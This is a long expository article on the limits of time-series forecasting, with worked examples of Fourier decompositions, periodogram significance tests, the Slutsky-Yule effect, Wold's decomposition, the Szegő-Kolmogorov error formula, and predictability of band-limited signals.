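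Twenty-seven regular cycles are enough to estimate the average period and the usual drift, and therefore how quickly an ordinary forecast should lose accuracy. They are weak evidence about rare disruptions. Even if each cycle had a 10% chance of disruption, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing 27 cycles in a row without one. The record before 2016 was therefore just about compatible with a disruption every 23 years on average.

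A past rate also doesn't have to continue. Osprey and colleagues used climate models to project up to three disruptions per century in a much warmer climate. At three per century, the chance of a second one within four years would be about 11%. The 2019–20 event is a reason to suspect a higher rate, but two events are too few to establish one. Disruptions may not need an outside cause, since Renaud and colleagues found that the regular reversal can break down in simplified models driven by constant waves.

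Similarly, a forecaster with only the sunspot record since 1715 would have no example of a *grand minimum*, a period of several decades in which sunspots almost disappear. The radiocarbon reconstructions contain six in almost three thousand years. If grand minima occurred at random, the chance of one beginning in the next hundred years would be about one in five. But Usoskin and colleagues find that they tend to cluster, which makes any such estimate uncertain.

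Knowing what sets a cycle's timing can justify more confidence that it will stay regular than its record alone. In 2016, some unusually strong waves from the north were enough to shift the timing of the winds above the equator. A similar shift in the astronomical timing of the tides would require a change in the orbit of the Moon or the Earth, or in the Earth's rotation.

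## What writing a series as a sum of sine waves shows

One argument for calling every series predictable is that any series is a sum of sine waves, and a forecaster can extend each wave forever. Tide tables do work this way, by adding up 37 waves.

The mistake is to assume that the forecaster can know the waves' amplitudes and phases in advance. These are calculated from every value in the series. If the series includes the values to be forecast, the waves add up to the correct values, but the forecaster would already need those values to do the calculation. The forecaster can do the calculation with past values alone, but then the waves are guaranteed to match only the past. Schuster warned in 1898 that a Fourier series fitted to a finite record "gives correct values only within that interval".

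### The discrete Fourier transform of four numbers

Statisticians call the calculation the *discrete Fourier transform*. For a record of N values, x(0) to x(N−1), it uses only waves that complete a whole number of cycles, k, over the record:

x(t) = a₀ + Σ [ aₖ cos(2πkt/N) + bₖ sin(2πkt/N) ]

The constant a₀ is the average of the record. The other coefficients come from multiplying the record by each wave in turn:

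aₖ = (2/N) Σ x(t) cos(2πkt/N)

bₖ = (2/N) Σ x(t) sin(2πkt/N)

This works because the product of two different waves adds up to zero over the record, so the other waves don't affect the result. If N is even, the fastest wave alternates between plus and minus, and the formula for its coefficient uses 1/N instead of 2/N.

The record 2, −1, 3, 0 has an average of 1. For the wave with a period of four steps, the cosine coefficient a₁ is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 and the sine coefficient b₁ is (−1 − 0)/2 = −0.5. For the alternating wave, the coefficient is (2 + 1 + 3 − 0)/4 = 1.5.

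| Time | Constant | Wave of period 4 | Wave of period 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 (forecast) | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The three components reproduce all four values exactly. At time 4 each component starts to repeat, so the next four forecasts are 2, −1, 3 and 0. The method can only repeat the record, because every wave completes a whole number of cycles over the record's length.

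The exact fit is no evidence that the waves will continue. Pollock points out in *Time-Series Analysis in the Frequency Domain* that the transform of a record always has as many coefficients as the record has values, so it rewrites the data without adding or losing anything. If the fifth value turns out to be 6, the transform of all five values has an average of 2 and waves with periods of 5 and 2.5 steps. It no longer contains the waves that fitted the first four values.

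Applied to ten rolls of a die, the method predicts that the eleventh roll will repeat the first. This is right one time in six, like any other guess. The method repeats past noise, as a seasonal naive forecast does, so its mean squared error is twice that of always forecasting the average, 3.5. Its explained share relative to that average is therefore −100%.

The method can fail even when the series has a real cycle. Suppose the running example's record covers ten and a half years, from a July to a December. The next month is January, but the sum of the waves repeats the record from its start, so the forecast is July's temperature. Over the following six months the mean squared error is about 208, compared with 54 for always forecasting 10 degrees.

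### Waves with random amplitudes

A stronger version of the argument relies on a theorem by the mathematician Harald Cramér, which covers a series' whole past and future instead of a finite record. Babayan and Ginovyan (2022), in *Asymptotic behavior of the prediction error for stationary sequences*, state it for any stationary series. In the simplest case, all the variance is at a few separate frequencies, and the series is

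x(t) = Σ [ Aⱼ cos(2πfⱼt) + Bⱼ sin(2πfⱼt) ]

The A's and B's are uncorrelated random numbers with mean zero, drawn once for the entire history of the series. The spectrum gives their variances, so a frequency with more variance tends to have a larger wave. If the variance is spread continuously over the frequencies, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many waves, each infinitely small. Pollock notes that this integral can represent a series that never repeats, unlike the transform's finite sum, which is always periodic.

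White noise can be represented this way because the theorem requires only that the series be stationary. In a finite example, the transform of 1,001 independent, normally distributed values gives an average and 500 waves, and the 1,000 coefficients of those waves are also independent and have equal variance. Conversely, if we draw the average and the coefficients at random and add up the waves, we get white noise. Although this noise consists of 500 perfectly regular waves, its first 1,000 values give no information about the last one.

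Forecasting depends on how many past values it takes to work out the random amplitudes. If the series is a single wave with a period of six steps, each value equals the previous value minus the one before that. Two values, such as 2 and 3, therefore fix all the rest: 1, −2, −3, −1, 2, 3 and so on. With ten waves of known periods, twenty values are enough. Babayan and Ginovyan explain that mathematicians call a random series deterministic if its infinite past allows a forecast without error. For white noise, no number of past values is enough. Many series lie between these extremes, and Wold's decomposition separates the part that the past determines from the part that it doesn't.

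Cramér's theorem applies equally to the single wave and to white noise, so it can't be a reason to call either of them predictable.

### The largest peak in pure noise

Chance also produces large waves, so extending only the largest ones does not ensure that a forecast follows real cycles. Schuster invented the periodogram to look for *hidden periodicities*, cycles too small to see beneath irregular fluctuations. Several scientists had reported a cycle of about 26 days in the weather and the Earth's magnetism and linked it to the Sun's rotation. Schuster objected that nobody had worked out how large a cycle chance alone would produce.

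The spectrum of white noise is flat, but in an actual record the power at each frequency (the squared amplitude of its wave) varies widely around the average. If the values are normally distributed, the chance that the power at a given frequency exceeds z times the average is e^(−z) (Fisher, 1929, *Tests of significance in harmonic analysis*). The power at any given frequency therefore exceeds three times the average about 5% of the time.

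The largest of many peaks is usually much higher. Among m independent frequencies, the smallest peak averages 1/m of the mean power. The gap between it and the next averages 1/(m − 1), and so on up to the last gap, which averages 1. The expected size of the largest peak, as a multiple of the mean, is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For 500 frequencies, which require a record of about 1,000 values, the sum is 6.8. At one frequency chosen beforehand, a peak that high would occur in only about one record in 900. Someone who searches all 500 and tests the highest peak as if its frequency had been chosen beforehand will find a "significant" cycle in almost any noise.

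*Significance Tests for Periodogram Peaks* (2007) describes a test that accounts for the number of frequencies searched. In pure noise, the chance that the power at one or more of m frequencies exceeds z times the mean is 1 − (1 − e^(−z))^m. With 500 frequencies, this chance falls to 5% when z is about 9.2.

That formula assumes that the analyst knows the variance of the noise. Fisher avoided the problem by dividing the largest peak by the sum of all the peaks. If the result is g, the chance of a value at least as large in pure noise is

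Σ (−1)^(k−1) × m! / (k! (m − k)!) × (1 − kg)^(m−1)

where the sum runs over k from 1 up to the largest whole number below 1/g. *Unveiling sub-parsec supermassive black hole binary candidates in active galactic nuclei* (2020) uses this test to look for regular changes in the brightness of distant galaxies. With 500 frequencies, the largest peak needs about 1.8% of the total power, or 9.1 times the mean, to pass at the 5% level. A strong cycle can hide a weaker one by inflating the total, so the statistician Peter Whittle extended the test by removing the largest peak before testing the second, as *Discrete Fourier Transform Approximations Based on the Cooley-Tukey Radix-2 Algorithm* (2024) explains.

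One of Schuster's examples was Unterweger's claim that sunspot activity had cycles of roughly a month. Unterweger had tried twenty periods between 24 and 37 days. The largest amplitude was 20.8 and the average was 12.7. Schuster judged that chance would produce about the same result. If the twenty results were independent, pure noise would give a largest amplitude at least this high relative to the average about 92% of the time.

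Choosing the largest waves also makes noise look easier to forecast than it is. Of 500 waves in white noise, the 25 largest contain about 20% of the variance on average, so their sum has an explained share of about 20% on the record used to choose them. On new values the explained share is about −20%, because the forecast's variation is unrelated to the outcome and adds to the error.

The limited length of a record can create false peaks too, even without noise. Schuster showed that in a year of tidal observations, a wave with a period of 29.53 days would also produce smaller peaks near 26 and 33 days, each with about a fifth of the main peak's amplitude. An analyst might mistake the 26-day peak for an effect of the Sun's rotation. A longer record reveals the mistake, because the false peaks move closer to the true one.

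### Cycles created by averaging

These tests assume that the noise is white. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky showed in 1927 how easily cycles appear when it isn't. The experiments are in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (1937), the English version of his paper.

Slutsky took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery and replaced each with the sum of ten consecutive digits. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so the correlation between them is 0.9. A graph of the sums rises and falls in long waves. Slutsky plotted one stretch of the sums beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves looked very similar.

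The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because Slutsky could choose which 126 sums to plot and how to scale them. A broader comparison used a second series, made by adding up the sums ten at a time. The standard deviation of the lengths of its rises and falls was 48.6% of their average, close to the 47.0% for 93 business cycles in twelve other countries. This comparison also depended on judgement, since Slutsky left out rises and falls that seemed too small to count.

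Averaging random numbers produces waves because it shrinks fast fluctuations much more than slow ones. A ten-step average keeps 90% of the height of a wave with a period of 40 steps, but only 14% of the height of one with a period of four. White noise contains both in equal measure, so what remains after averaging is mostly slow. Udny Yule reached a similar result independently, and economists call the appearance of cycles in averaged random numbers the *Slutsky–Yule effect* (Mahon and Davies, 2009, *The Meaning of Slutsky*).

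Someone who knows the lottery digits drawn so far can forecast the next sum well, because nine of its ten digits are already known. The explained share is 90% one step ahead and 50% five steps ahead. It is zero from ten steps on, because none of the digits has been drawn yet. The graph will keep rising and falling, but nobody can predict the timing that far ahead.

Fitting sine waves to such a series can make it seem far more regular. Slutsky subtracted the five slowest waves from 240 consecutive values of the second series and found that a wave with a period of 40 steps followed the remainder for six cycles. Slutsky then removed that wave too and fitted further curves to what was left. These matched it well for three or four cycles at a time and then stopped fitting.

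Slutsky also proved that adding neighbouring values in a random series many times, and then taking differences between neighbours many times, can bring the series as close as one likes to a perfect sine wave over any fixed stretch. With three additions for every difference, the period approaches six steps. With 300 additions and 100 differences, each value depends on 401 of the original random numbers. Values more than 400 steps apart share none of them, so the wave's phase at one point gives no information about its phase 401 steps later.

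A test designed for white noise would also often detect a cycle in the running example's residual, which has none. The residual's slowest waves have about three times the average power, so in a record of about 1,000 months, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one more than 90% of the time. Slutsky derived a formula for the expected power at each frequency, given the autocorrelations. An analyst can use it to compare each peak with the noise expected at that frequency instead of with the overall average.

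Analysts sometimes create false cycles by smoothing their data before they analyze it. Schuster warned against this in 1898. Averaging five days at a time leaves 94% of the height of a 26-day wave, but only 4% of the height of a wave five times as fast. The 26-day wave would then stand out from the faster waves even if the original data were pure noise.

*Chancing an interpretation* (Barnett 2006) distinguishes a "statistical" reading of Slutsky's result, in which the cycles come from the analyst's calculations, from a "real" one, in which they arise in the economy because the effects of random events, such as a failed harvest or an invention, last for years and add up. According to Mahon and Davies, Slutsky seems to have favoured the real reading, which later influenced economists. In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott estimated that random changes in productivity caused 70% of the fluctuations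 in US economic growth after the Second World War. Lawrence Summers objected that Prescott had not shown what these shocks were. If the real reading is right, economists may be able to forecast how the present boom or recession will fade, but not when the next one will begin.

### Finding cycles that continue

When a series contains regular cycles, a few waves can describe most of it. *Historical Contributions in the Search for Hidden Periodicities* gives an example of 60 values that combine a wave of period 5 and amplitude 2, a wave of period 13 and amplitude 1, and noise of at most 0.2 in either direction. The periodogram has peaks close to both periods. Extending every wave in the transform only repeats the record, which puts the 13-step wave out of phase and gives an explained share of about 29%. The share rises to more than 99% if the forecaster extends only the two real waves, with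 the correct periods.

The second forecast is better because it leaves out the noise and because its waves don't have to fit into the record a whole number of times. Since 13 does not divide 60, the transform has no wave with a period of 13, and the nearest ones have periods of 12 and 15. A forecast that used a period of 12 would slip by a sixth of a cycle every 26 steps. Tide forecasters avoid both problems because they take the periods from astronomy and have 8,760 hourly readings a year for estimating the rest.

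Without a theory that supplies the period, an analyst has to search for it, and the best check is whether the cycle continues in new data. If the first part of a record suggests a cycle at one frequency, the analyst needs to test only that frequency on the rest. If the noise is white, a peak of three times the average is then significant at the 5% level, compared with 9.2 times in a search of 500 frequencies. A cycle with a steady period should also have the phase predicted from the first part.

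Detecting a small cycle requires a long record, because in a short one the cycle doesn't stand out from the waves that chance produces. By Schuster's rule, detecting a lunar cycle that changes the frequency of magnetic storms by 1% would take about 283,000 storms.

Schuster found the evidence for the 26-day cycle suggestive but incomplete. In nine sets of magnetic measurements, researchers had tried periods of 24, 25, 26, 27 and 28 days. No set was convincing alone, but six had their largest amplitude at 26 days and none at 24 or 28. Several sets came from the same observatories, so the nine were not independent tests. Thunderstorm records gave better support, as the meteorologist Wilhelm von Bezold had found similar results in them for two separate stretches of time. Schuster still wanted more study, and noted that even a real cycle of this length need not come from the Sun's rotation. If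 the Moon's monthly effect on the weather varied with the seasons, the combination would include a 25.4-day wave.

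## What the spectrum says about the best possible forecast

Cramér's theorem covers both white noise and a single perfect wave, which differ in how their variance is spread over the frequencies. For a stationary series, the spectrum alone determines how accurate a forecast can be if it is *linear*, meaning that it multiplies past values by fixed weights and adds them up.

### Wold's decomposition

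In 1938 the statistician Herman Wold showed that any stationary series with mean zero is the sum of two parts that are uncorrelated with each other:

x(t) = s(t) + r(t)

r(t) = e(t) + a₁e(t−1) + a₂e(t−2) + …

The part s is deterministic, so a linear formula applied to the infinite past forecasts it without error. The part r is a weighted sum of present and past values of a white noise e. Bingham (2012), in *Szegö's theorem and its probabilistic descendants*, calls e(t) the innovation, "the new random input" at time t. A forecaster with the whole past can work out every earlier innovation but not the next one. The smallest possible mean squared error of a linear one-step-ahead forecast is therefore the variance of e.

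If the forecast error for s is zero one step ahead, it is zero at every horizon. The error for r grows towards the full variance of r as the horizon lengthens, because more of the innovations that determine r have yet to occur.

The running example is not stationary as it stands, but it becomes stationary if someone draws the starting month at random and hides the calendar from the forecaster. After subtracting the average of 10 degrees, s is the yearly cycle, with a variance of 50, and r is the residual:

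r(t) = e(t) + 0.5e(t−1) + 0.25e(t−2) + …

A forecaster who isn't told the month can work it out from a long enough record, so the best one-month-ahead forecast still has a mean squared error of 3, the variance of e.

Babayan and Ginovyan warn that something "deterministic" in this sense can still depend on chance. One of their examples is white noise plus a number that chance picks once and never changes. Suppose someone draws such a number in secret and adds it to every result in an endless series of coin tosses, scored +1 and −1. Nobody knows the number at the start, but after 10,000 tosses the average gives it to within about 0.01, and the infinite past gives it exactly. The number is the deterministic part of the series even though chance alone determined it. Waves with random amplitudes are deterministic for the same reason. As Bingham puts it, the only randomness is "at −∞". Conversely,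 a series that follows an exact nonlinear rule can count as nondeterministic, because linear formulas may be unable to exploit the rule.

### The geometric mean of the spectrum

Wold's theorem says that an innovation variance exists but does not say how large it is. A formula that Gábor Szegő proved in 1920 as pure mathematics, and that Andrey Kolmogorov connected with forecasting in 1941, gives the answer. Let f(λ) be the spectral density, the variance per unit of frequency, with the frequency λ measured in radians per step and running from −π to π. The smallest one-step error is

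σ² = 2π exp[ (1/2π) ∫ ln f(λ) dλ ]

The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10, while their ordinary average is 50.5. So the smallest error is 2π times the geometric mean of the spectral density. The factor of 2π depends only on the units of frequency. TU Berlin's *Linear Prediction and Kolmogorov-Szego*, a chapter of an online textbook, measures frequency in cycles per step and gives the same formula without it.

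The variance of the series is 2π times the *ordinary* average of the spectral density. Dividing the error by the variance therefore gives

share that cannot be forecast = geometric mean of f / ordinary mean of f

A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are equal. White noise has a flat spectrum, so its share is 100%. The share shrinks as the spectrum becomes more uneven.

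For a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ and innovations of variance v, the spectral density is

f(λ) = (v/2π) / (1 − 2φ cos λ + φ²)

The denominator has a geometric mean of 1 whenever φ is between −1 and 1, because its product over N evenly spaced frequencies, starting from zero, is (1 − φ^N)², which approaches 1 as N grows. The geometric mean of f is therefore v/2π, and the smallest error is v, which is the variance of the fresh noise, as expected. The variance of the series is v/(1 − φ²), so the share of that variance that cannot be forecast is 1 − φ², or 19% when φ = 0.9.

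The table compares four spectra. The second is a quiz question from TU Berlin, and its share follows from the formula.

| Series | Strongest frequency ÷ weakest | Share that cannot be forecast |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1 | 100% |
| Spectrum proportional to 2 + cos λ | 3 | 93% |
| Residual of the running example | 9 | 75% |
| Autoregression with coefficient 0.9 | 361 | 19% |

A linear forecast is good only if the spectrum is very uneven. When slow fluctuations are three times as strong as fast ones, the forecast can remove only 7% of the variance, even though the slow fluctuations look like a clear pattern on a graph.

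### Why the geometric mean appears

A linear forecast with weights c₁, c₂ and so on has the error

x(t) − c₁x(t−1) − c₂x(t−2) − …

Calculating this error is a form of filtering. At each frequency it multiplies the spectrum by a factor, the squared gain, which depends on the weights:

|1 − c₁e^(−iλ) − c₂e^(−2iλ) − …|²

Lower gain reduces the forecast error, but the gain cannot be tiny at every frequency. The weight on x(t) has to be 1, since x(t) is the value to be forecast, and this prevents the geometric mean of the squared gain from falling below 1. A filter that weakens some frequencies must therefore strengthen others. For the autoregression with φ = 0.9, the best weights are c₁ = 0.9 and zero for the rest. The squared gain is then 0.01 at the slowest frequencies, where the series has most of its variance, and 3.61 at the fastest, where it has very little.

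Filtering therefore cannot reduce the geometric mean of the spectrum. The error's variance depends on the ordinary mean of its spectrum, which is at least as large as the geometric mean. The variance is smallest when the two means are equal, which requires a flat spectrum. A flat spectrum means the errors are uncorrelated. If they were correlated, the forecaster could use past errors to improve the next forecast.

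### Exact cycles and wandering ones

Exact periodic components don't affect the formula's result, because their variance sits on infinitely narrow lines that are not part of the spectral density. Babayan and Ginovyan call this independence "remarkable". Wold's decomposition explains it. A forecaster who knows the infinite past can work out the amplitude and phase of every exact wave and subtract them all, which leaves only the error in forecasting r. If the running example's cycle swung 1,000 degrees either side of its midpoint instead of 10, the smallest possible error would still be 3.

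The cycle does affect the error's *share* of the total variance, because it adds to that total. The error of 3 is 5.6% of the total variance of 54, but 75% of the residual's variance of 4. These percentages match the earlier explained shares of 94.4% with the overall average as the baseline and 25% with the monthly average.

When a cycle's timing wanders, its spectrum has a rounded peak, which does count in the formula. For example, an 11-year cycle measured once a year, with cycle lengths that vary by 10% and no other noise, can be forecast one year ahead with an error of about 5% of the variance, and no longer record would reduce that error. The cycle's autocorrelation determines its spectrum, and the spectrum's geometric mean gives this figure.

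### A gap in the spectrum

Suppose a series has no variance in some range of frequencies. The logarithm of its spectrum is minus infinity there, so the average logarithm over all frequencies is also minus infinity, and the geometric mean of the spectrum is zero. The series can then be forecast perfectly from its infinite past, however narrow the range is and however irregular the series looks.

This is possible because the filter, which must strengthen some frequencies in order to weaken others, can do all the strengthening in the gap, where the signal has no power. Its gain at all other frequencies can then be as small as we like.

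Having no variance at a single frequency is usually not enough to make a series perfectly predictable. For example, if a coin is tossed repeatedly and scored +1 or −1, the spectrum of the changes from each toss to the next is proportional to 1 − cos λ, which is zero at λ = 0. Yet half the variance of these changes cannot be forecast, because it comes from the next toss, which earlier tosses don't help predict. The logarithm of the spectrum goes to minus infinity at λ = 0, but slowly enough that its average over all frequencies stays finite.

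The infinite past is a lot to ask for, so the practical question is how quickly the error falls as the record grows. Rosenblatt (1957), in *Some Purely Deterministic Processes*, answered it for a spectrum that is continuous and positive on a single arc of frequencies and zero elsewhere. If the arc has length 2α, out of the full 2π, the error after n observations is roughly proportional to

(sin(α/2))^(2n+1)

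so each further observation multiplies the squared error by sin²(α/2).

| Frequencies occupied | Factor for each further observation | Further observations for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.976 | 186 |
| 99% | 0.99975 | about 18,700 |

The rate describes long records, but it works well almost from the start. If the slower half of the frequencies is evenly occupied and the faster half is empty, one past value leaves 59% of the variance unexplained, two leave 32%, three leave 16% and four leave 8%. Seven leave about 1%. The best formula with two past values is roughly

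forecast = 1.07 × (latest value) − 0.68 × (the value before it)

which is a cautious way of extending the latest trend and allowing for it to turn.

*Partial autocorrelation* also describes this decline. At lag n, it is the correlation between two values n steps apart after subtracting the best linear prediction of each from the values between them. If it equals p, the nth observation multiplies the error by 1 − p². For white noise, p is zero at every lag, so no observation helps. For the first-order autoregression, it is φ at lag 1 and zero afterwards, so only the latest value helps. For the half-occupied spectrum, its size rises from 0.64 to 0.68 to 0.70 and settles at 0.71. The observation from a thousand steps ago therefore reduces the remaining error by about the same proportion as the one from ten steps ago. In most series, the partial autocorrelation fades with lag, so very old observations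 barely improve the forecast.

The position of the gap matters as well as its width. Suppose the occupied half is the middle of the frequency range, with periods between 2⅔ and 8 steps. The spectrum then has two occupied arcs, one for positive and one for negative frequencies. A formula from Babayan and Ginovyan gives a factor of 0.71 per observation instead of 0.5, so a hundredfold cut takes about 13 observations. If the density is level across the band, values an odd number of steps apart are uncorrelated, so only every second past value helps and the forecaster needs twice as many.

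If the gap is completely empty, the *height* of the spectrum inside the occupied range has no effect on the long-run rate at which the forecast improves, whether most of the variance is at slow or fast frequencies. If there is no gap, the forecast cannot improve exponentially, even for a deterministic series.

Rosenblatt was interested in such series partly because of ocean waves. In Neumann's theoretical model of storm waves, the spectrum was positive except at one point, but it fell towards zero so steeply there that the waves could be forecast perfectly from their infinite past. Nobody could solve the forecasting problem for Neumann's spectrum, so Rosenblatt used calculations by Szegő to study a similar one. For that spectrum, the forecast error falls only as a power of n, the number of past observations. If the error falls as 1/n, making it a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times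 as many observations.

### Forecasting a smooth curve through coin tosses

Sampling a smooth signal often enough also leaves a gap in the spectrum. A continuous signal is *band-limited* if it contains no waves above some highest frequency, and the *Nyquist rate* is twice that frequency. Sampling faster than the Nyquist rate leaves an empty band at the top of the frequency range. Papoulis (1985) showed in *A note on the predictability of band-limited processes* that past samples alone then determine the signal, even if the sampling rate is only slightly above the Nyquist rate.

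This seems to imply, absurdly, that coin tosses can be predicted. If we toss a coin once a second, we can join the results with the curve that contains no wave faster than half a cycle per second. Readings of the curve once a second repeat the tosses, which are white noise. Readings taken 1% more often occupy only about 99% of the available frequencies. Their spectrum therefore has a gap, so their infinite past determines the rest of the curve, including all future tosses.

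The mathematics is correct, but it requires a record that no forecaster could have, because nobody can draw the curve up to the present without knowing future tosses. Each toss affects the curve's height at all times, before and after it, except at the moments of the other tosses. Halfway between the two latest tosses, for example, the height includes the next toss multiplied by −0.21 and the one after that multiplied by 0.13. Readings of the curve can predict the coin only because whoever drew the curve already knew the future results.

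### A little noise in the gap

A real gap in the spectrum is also never quite empty, because instruments add noise. Rosenblatt conceded that "in practice there is always some noise". We can use the formula to calculate how much this noise affects the best possible forecast.

Suppose that half the frequencies are occupied, all at the same level, and that the other half contain noise at one millionth of that level. The geometric mean of 1 and 0.000001 is 0.001, and the ordinary mean is 0.5. The share of the variance that cannot be forecast is therefore 0.001/0.5, or 0.2%, instead of zero. This error is still small, but it is about 2,000 times as large as the noise that causes it, which makes up only a millionth of the variance. The error is larger because the filter has to strengthen the noise a thousandfold in order to weaken the occupied half a thousandfold.

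Noise harms the forecast much more when the gap is narrower. Each figure in the table is the share of the series that cannot be forecast, given how much of the frequency range the series occupies and how strong the noise is in the rest.

| Frequencies occupied | Noise at 1/100 | Noise at one millionth | Noise at one trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 90% | 70% | 28% | 7% |
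| 99% | 96% | 88% | 77% |

Without noise, every entry would be zero. When 99% of the frequencies are occupied, noise at a trillionth of the signal's level makes more than three quarters of the variance impossible to forecast.

Rounding alone can add enough noise to make a forecast noticeably worse. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, with their variance spread evenly over half the frequencies, and a thermometer rounds them to the nearest 0.1 degrees. The rounding errors are close to white noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 degrees. The best forecast of the next reading then has a typical error of about 0.64 degrees, more than twenty times the typical rounding error.

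The damage grows quickly with the horizon. TU Berlin gives the smallest error d steps ahead as the sum of the first d squared coefficients in Wold's formula for r, multiplied by the innovation variance. For the half-occupied spectrum with noise at one millionth, the shares that cannot be forecast are:

| Steps ahead | Share that cannot be forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 55% |
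| 8 | 82% |

Noise too faint to see on any graph makes the series mostly unforecastable within four steps, which is the period of the fastest wave in the occupied half of the spectrum. Without the noise, the series could be forecast forever.

*Oversampling of Stochastic Processes*, by Pollock, calls the perfect predictability of band-limited series "an analytic fantasy", because it requires infinitely many values and no observation errors. Such series still matter in practice. The fluctuations of US national income around its trend between 1968 and 2007 have nearly all their variance at low frequencies, and standard models fit such data badly because they assume innovations at every frequency. If the data are free of noise, the fitted model makes cycles die away too slowly. Measurement noise makes them die away too quickly in the model and can hide them completely. Pollock's remedy is to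 reconstruct the smooth curve and sample it less often, until no gap remains in the spectrum. The resampled series can't be forecast perfectly, even in theory, but the model fitted to it describes the data properly.

### Whether real signals have gaps

The electrical engineer David Slepian thought there was no answer to whether a real signal has an exact gap in its spectrum. *On Bandwidth* (Slepian, 1976) begins with a dilemma. A pair of copper wires cannot carry waves at the frequency of light, so the signals it carries must be band-limited. But a band-limited signal cannot start or stop, and any small piece of it determines all the rest. Real signals do start and stop, so they cannot be band-limited.

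Slepian resolves the difficulty by separating measurements from the mathematical models that describe them. A voltmeter gives a few digits. No measurement could show whether the voltage is a rational number, whether it changes continuously or whether it was exactly zero before noon. These are questions about the model, and so is whether a signal is exactly band-limited, because the answer depends on the signal's values in the infinitely distant past and future. Slepian calls it "a nonsense question" to ask whether a real signal is band-limited.

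Modellers may still assume a band limit for convenience, but Slepian requires that the quantities they intend to measure hardly change when they alter a detail that nobody can measure. A claim of perfect predictability fails this test when a slight, undetectable change in the gap in the spectrum raises the error from zero to 88%.

Slepian replaces the exact band limit with a measurable one. He treats two signals as the same if the energy of their difference is too small for the instruments to detect. A signal is then band-limited if removing everything above some frequency W makes no detectable difference, and time-limited if removing everything outside some period T makes none. Every signal of finite energy is both for some W and some T, whereas under the usual definitions only the zero signal can be both.

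Slepian then proves that describing all such signals takes about 2WT numbers when the product WT is large. For signals with frequencies up to 4,000 hertz, this is about 8,000 numbers per second, and better instruments do not change the rate. The result also resolves the paradox about prediction. The count grows in proportion to the signal's length, so each second adds about 8,000 numbers that the previous seconds do not determine. If one second determined the next, a two-second signal would need no more numbers than a one-second signal.

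A narrow spectrum is still useful to a forecaster despite Slepian's argument. With half the frequencies occupied and noise at one millionth, a linear forecast still explains 99.8% of the variance one step ahead, and few users would care about the missing 0.2%. This result hardly depends on whether the gap is exactly empty, but claims of perfect accuracy, accuracy at long horizons or any benefit from a very narrow gap do.

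### Limits of the formula

The formula covers only linear forecasts. If the series is normally distributed, the best forecast is linear anyway. Otherwise a nonlinear forecast may do better, and some nonlinear rules even produce series with a flat spectrum. Babayan and Ginovyan explain that theorists keep to linear forecasts because these depend only on the spectrum, while the general problem is much harder and requires knowing more about the series.

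The forecaster also has to know the spectrum, and the formula is most sensitive where the spectrum is weak and hardest to measure. Because the formula averages logarithms, a tenfold mistake at a weak frequency changes the result as much as one at a strong frequency. In the half-occupied example, someone who took the noise to be a hundred-millionth of the signal's level instead of a millionth would expect an error of 0.02% instead of 0.2%, even though the two noise levels differ by less than a millionth of the total variance. A short record makes the noise level harder to measure, because cutting a series off at both ends spreads variance from the occupied frequencies into the gap.

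Stationarity is another assumption. Bingham describes it as a strong restriction that real data are unlikely to satisfy exactly. For instance, the spectrum of British electricity demand before solar panels became common is a poor guide to demand afterwards. Bingham also warns that economists who apply methods for stationary series to non-stationary ones can give governments seriously misleading advice.

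The result applies to forecasts one step ahead, where a step is the time between measurements. If a series measured daily is a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9, the same series measured weekly is a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9⁷, or 0.48, which is the correlation between values a week apart. The share of the variance that cannot be forecast one step ahead is 19% in the daily data and 77% in the weekly data.

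## Forecasting a signal one frequency band at a time

In theory, a series with a gap in its spectrum can be predicted perfectly from its infinite past. This leads to a stronger argument that everything is predictable, because any series can be split into two parts that each have a gap. One part contains only the waves below some chosen frequency and the other only the waves above it, so each has no variance in the other's range. Each part can then be forecast perfectly, and adding the two forecasts gives a perfect forecast of the original series.

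This argument wrongly assumes that the forecaster can know the past of each part of the signal. The theorem it relies on is correct, and the argument doesn't require the forecaster to know any future amplitudes.

### Why nobody can make the split in time

Dokuchaev proved a version of the argument for continuous signals in *Predictability of band-limited, high-frequency, and mixed processes* (2007) and extended it to series measured at regular intervals in *On predictors for band-limited and high-frequency time series* (2012). The theorem concerns weighted sums of present and future values, such as half of today's value plus a quarter of tomorrow's, an eighth of the next day's and so on. If a series has no energy above some frequency, or none below it, a weighted sum of past values can approximate this sum as closely as one likes. A forecaster who has the low-frequency and high-frequency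 parts of a series up to the present can therefore forecast each part and add the results.

Dokuchaev then reasons that because series in general are not predictable, forecasters can't in general obtain both parts up to the present. An *ideal low-pass filter* keeps every wave below a chosen frequency and removes every wave above it. A *causal filter* uses only present and past values. No causal filter can act as an ideal low-pass filter for every series, because every series would then be predictable.

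Coin tosses, scored +1 and −1, show what goes wrong. The slower half of the frequencies in a long record of tosses x(t) is

slow(t) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.318 [x(t−1) + x(t+1)] − 0.106 [x(t−3) + x(t+3)] + …

The weight on a toss j steps away is sin(πj/2)/(πj), whether that toss is in the past or the future. Today's slow part therefore contains about a third of tomorrow's toss. Other methods of splitting a series have the same symmetry. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) includes a proof for the empirical wavelet transform.

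When the slow part covers the slower half of the frequencies, future tosses contribute 25% of its variance. When it covers the slowest fraction c, they contribute (1 − c)/2, which is 45% for the slowest tenth. For the slower half, the unknown share falls quickly as more tosses are observed, from 25% to 4.7% after one and to 2.5% after three.

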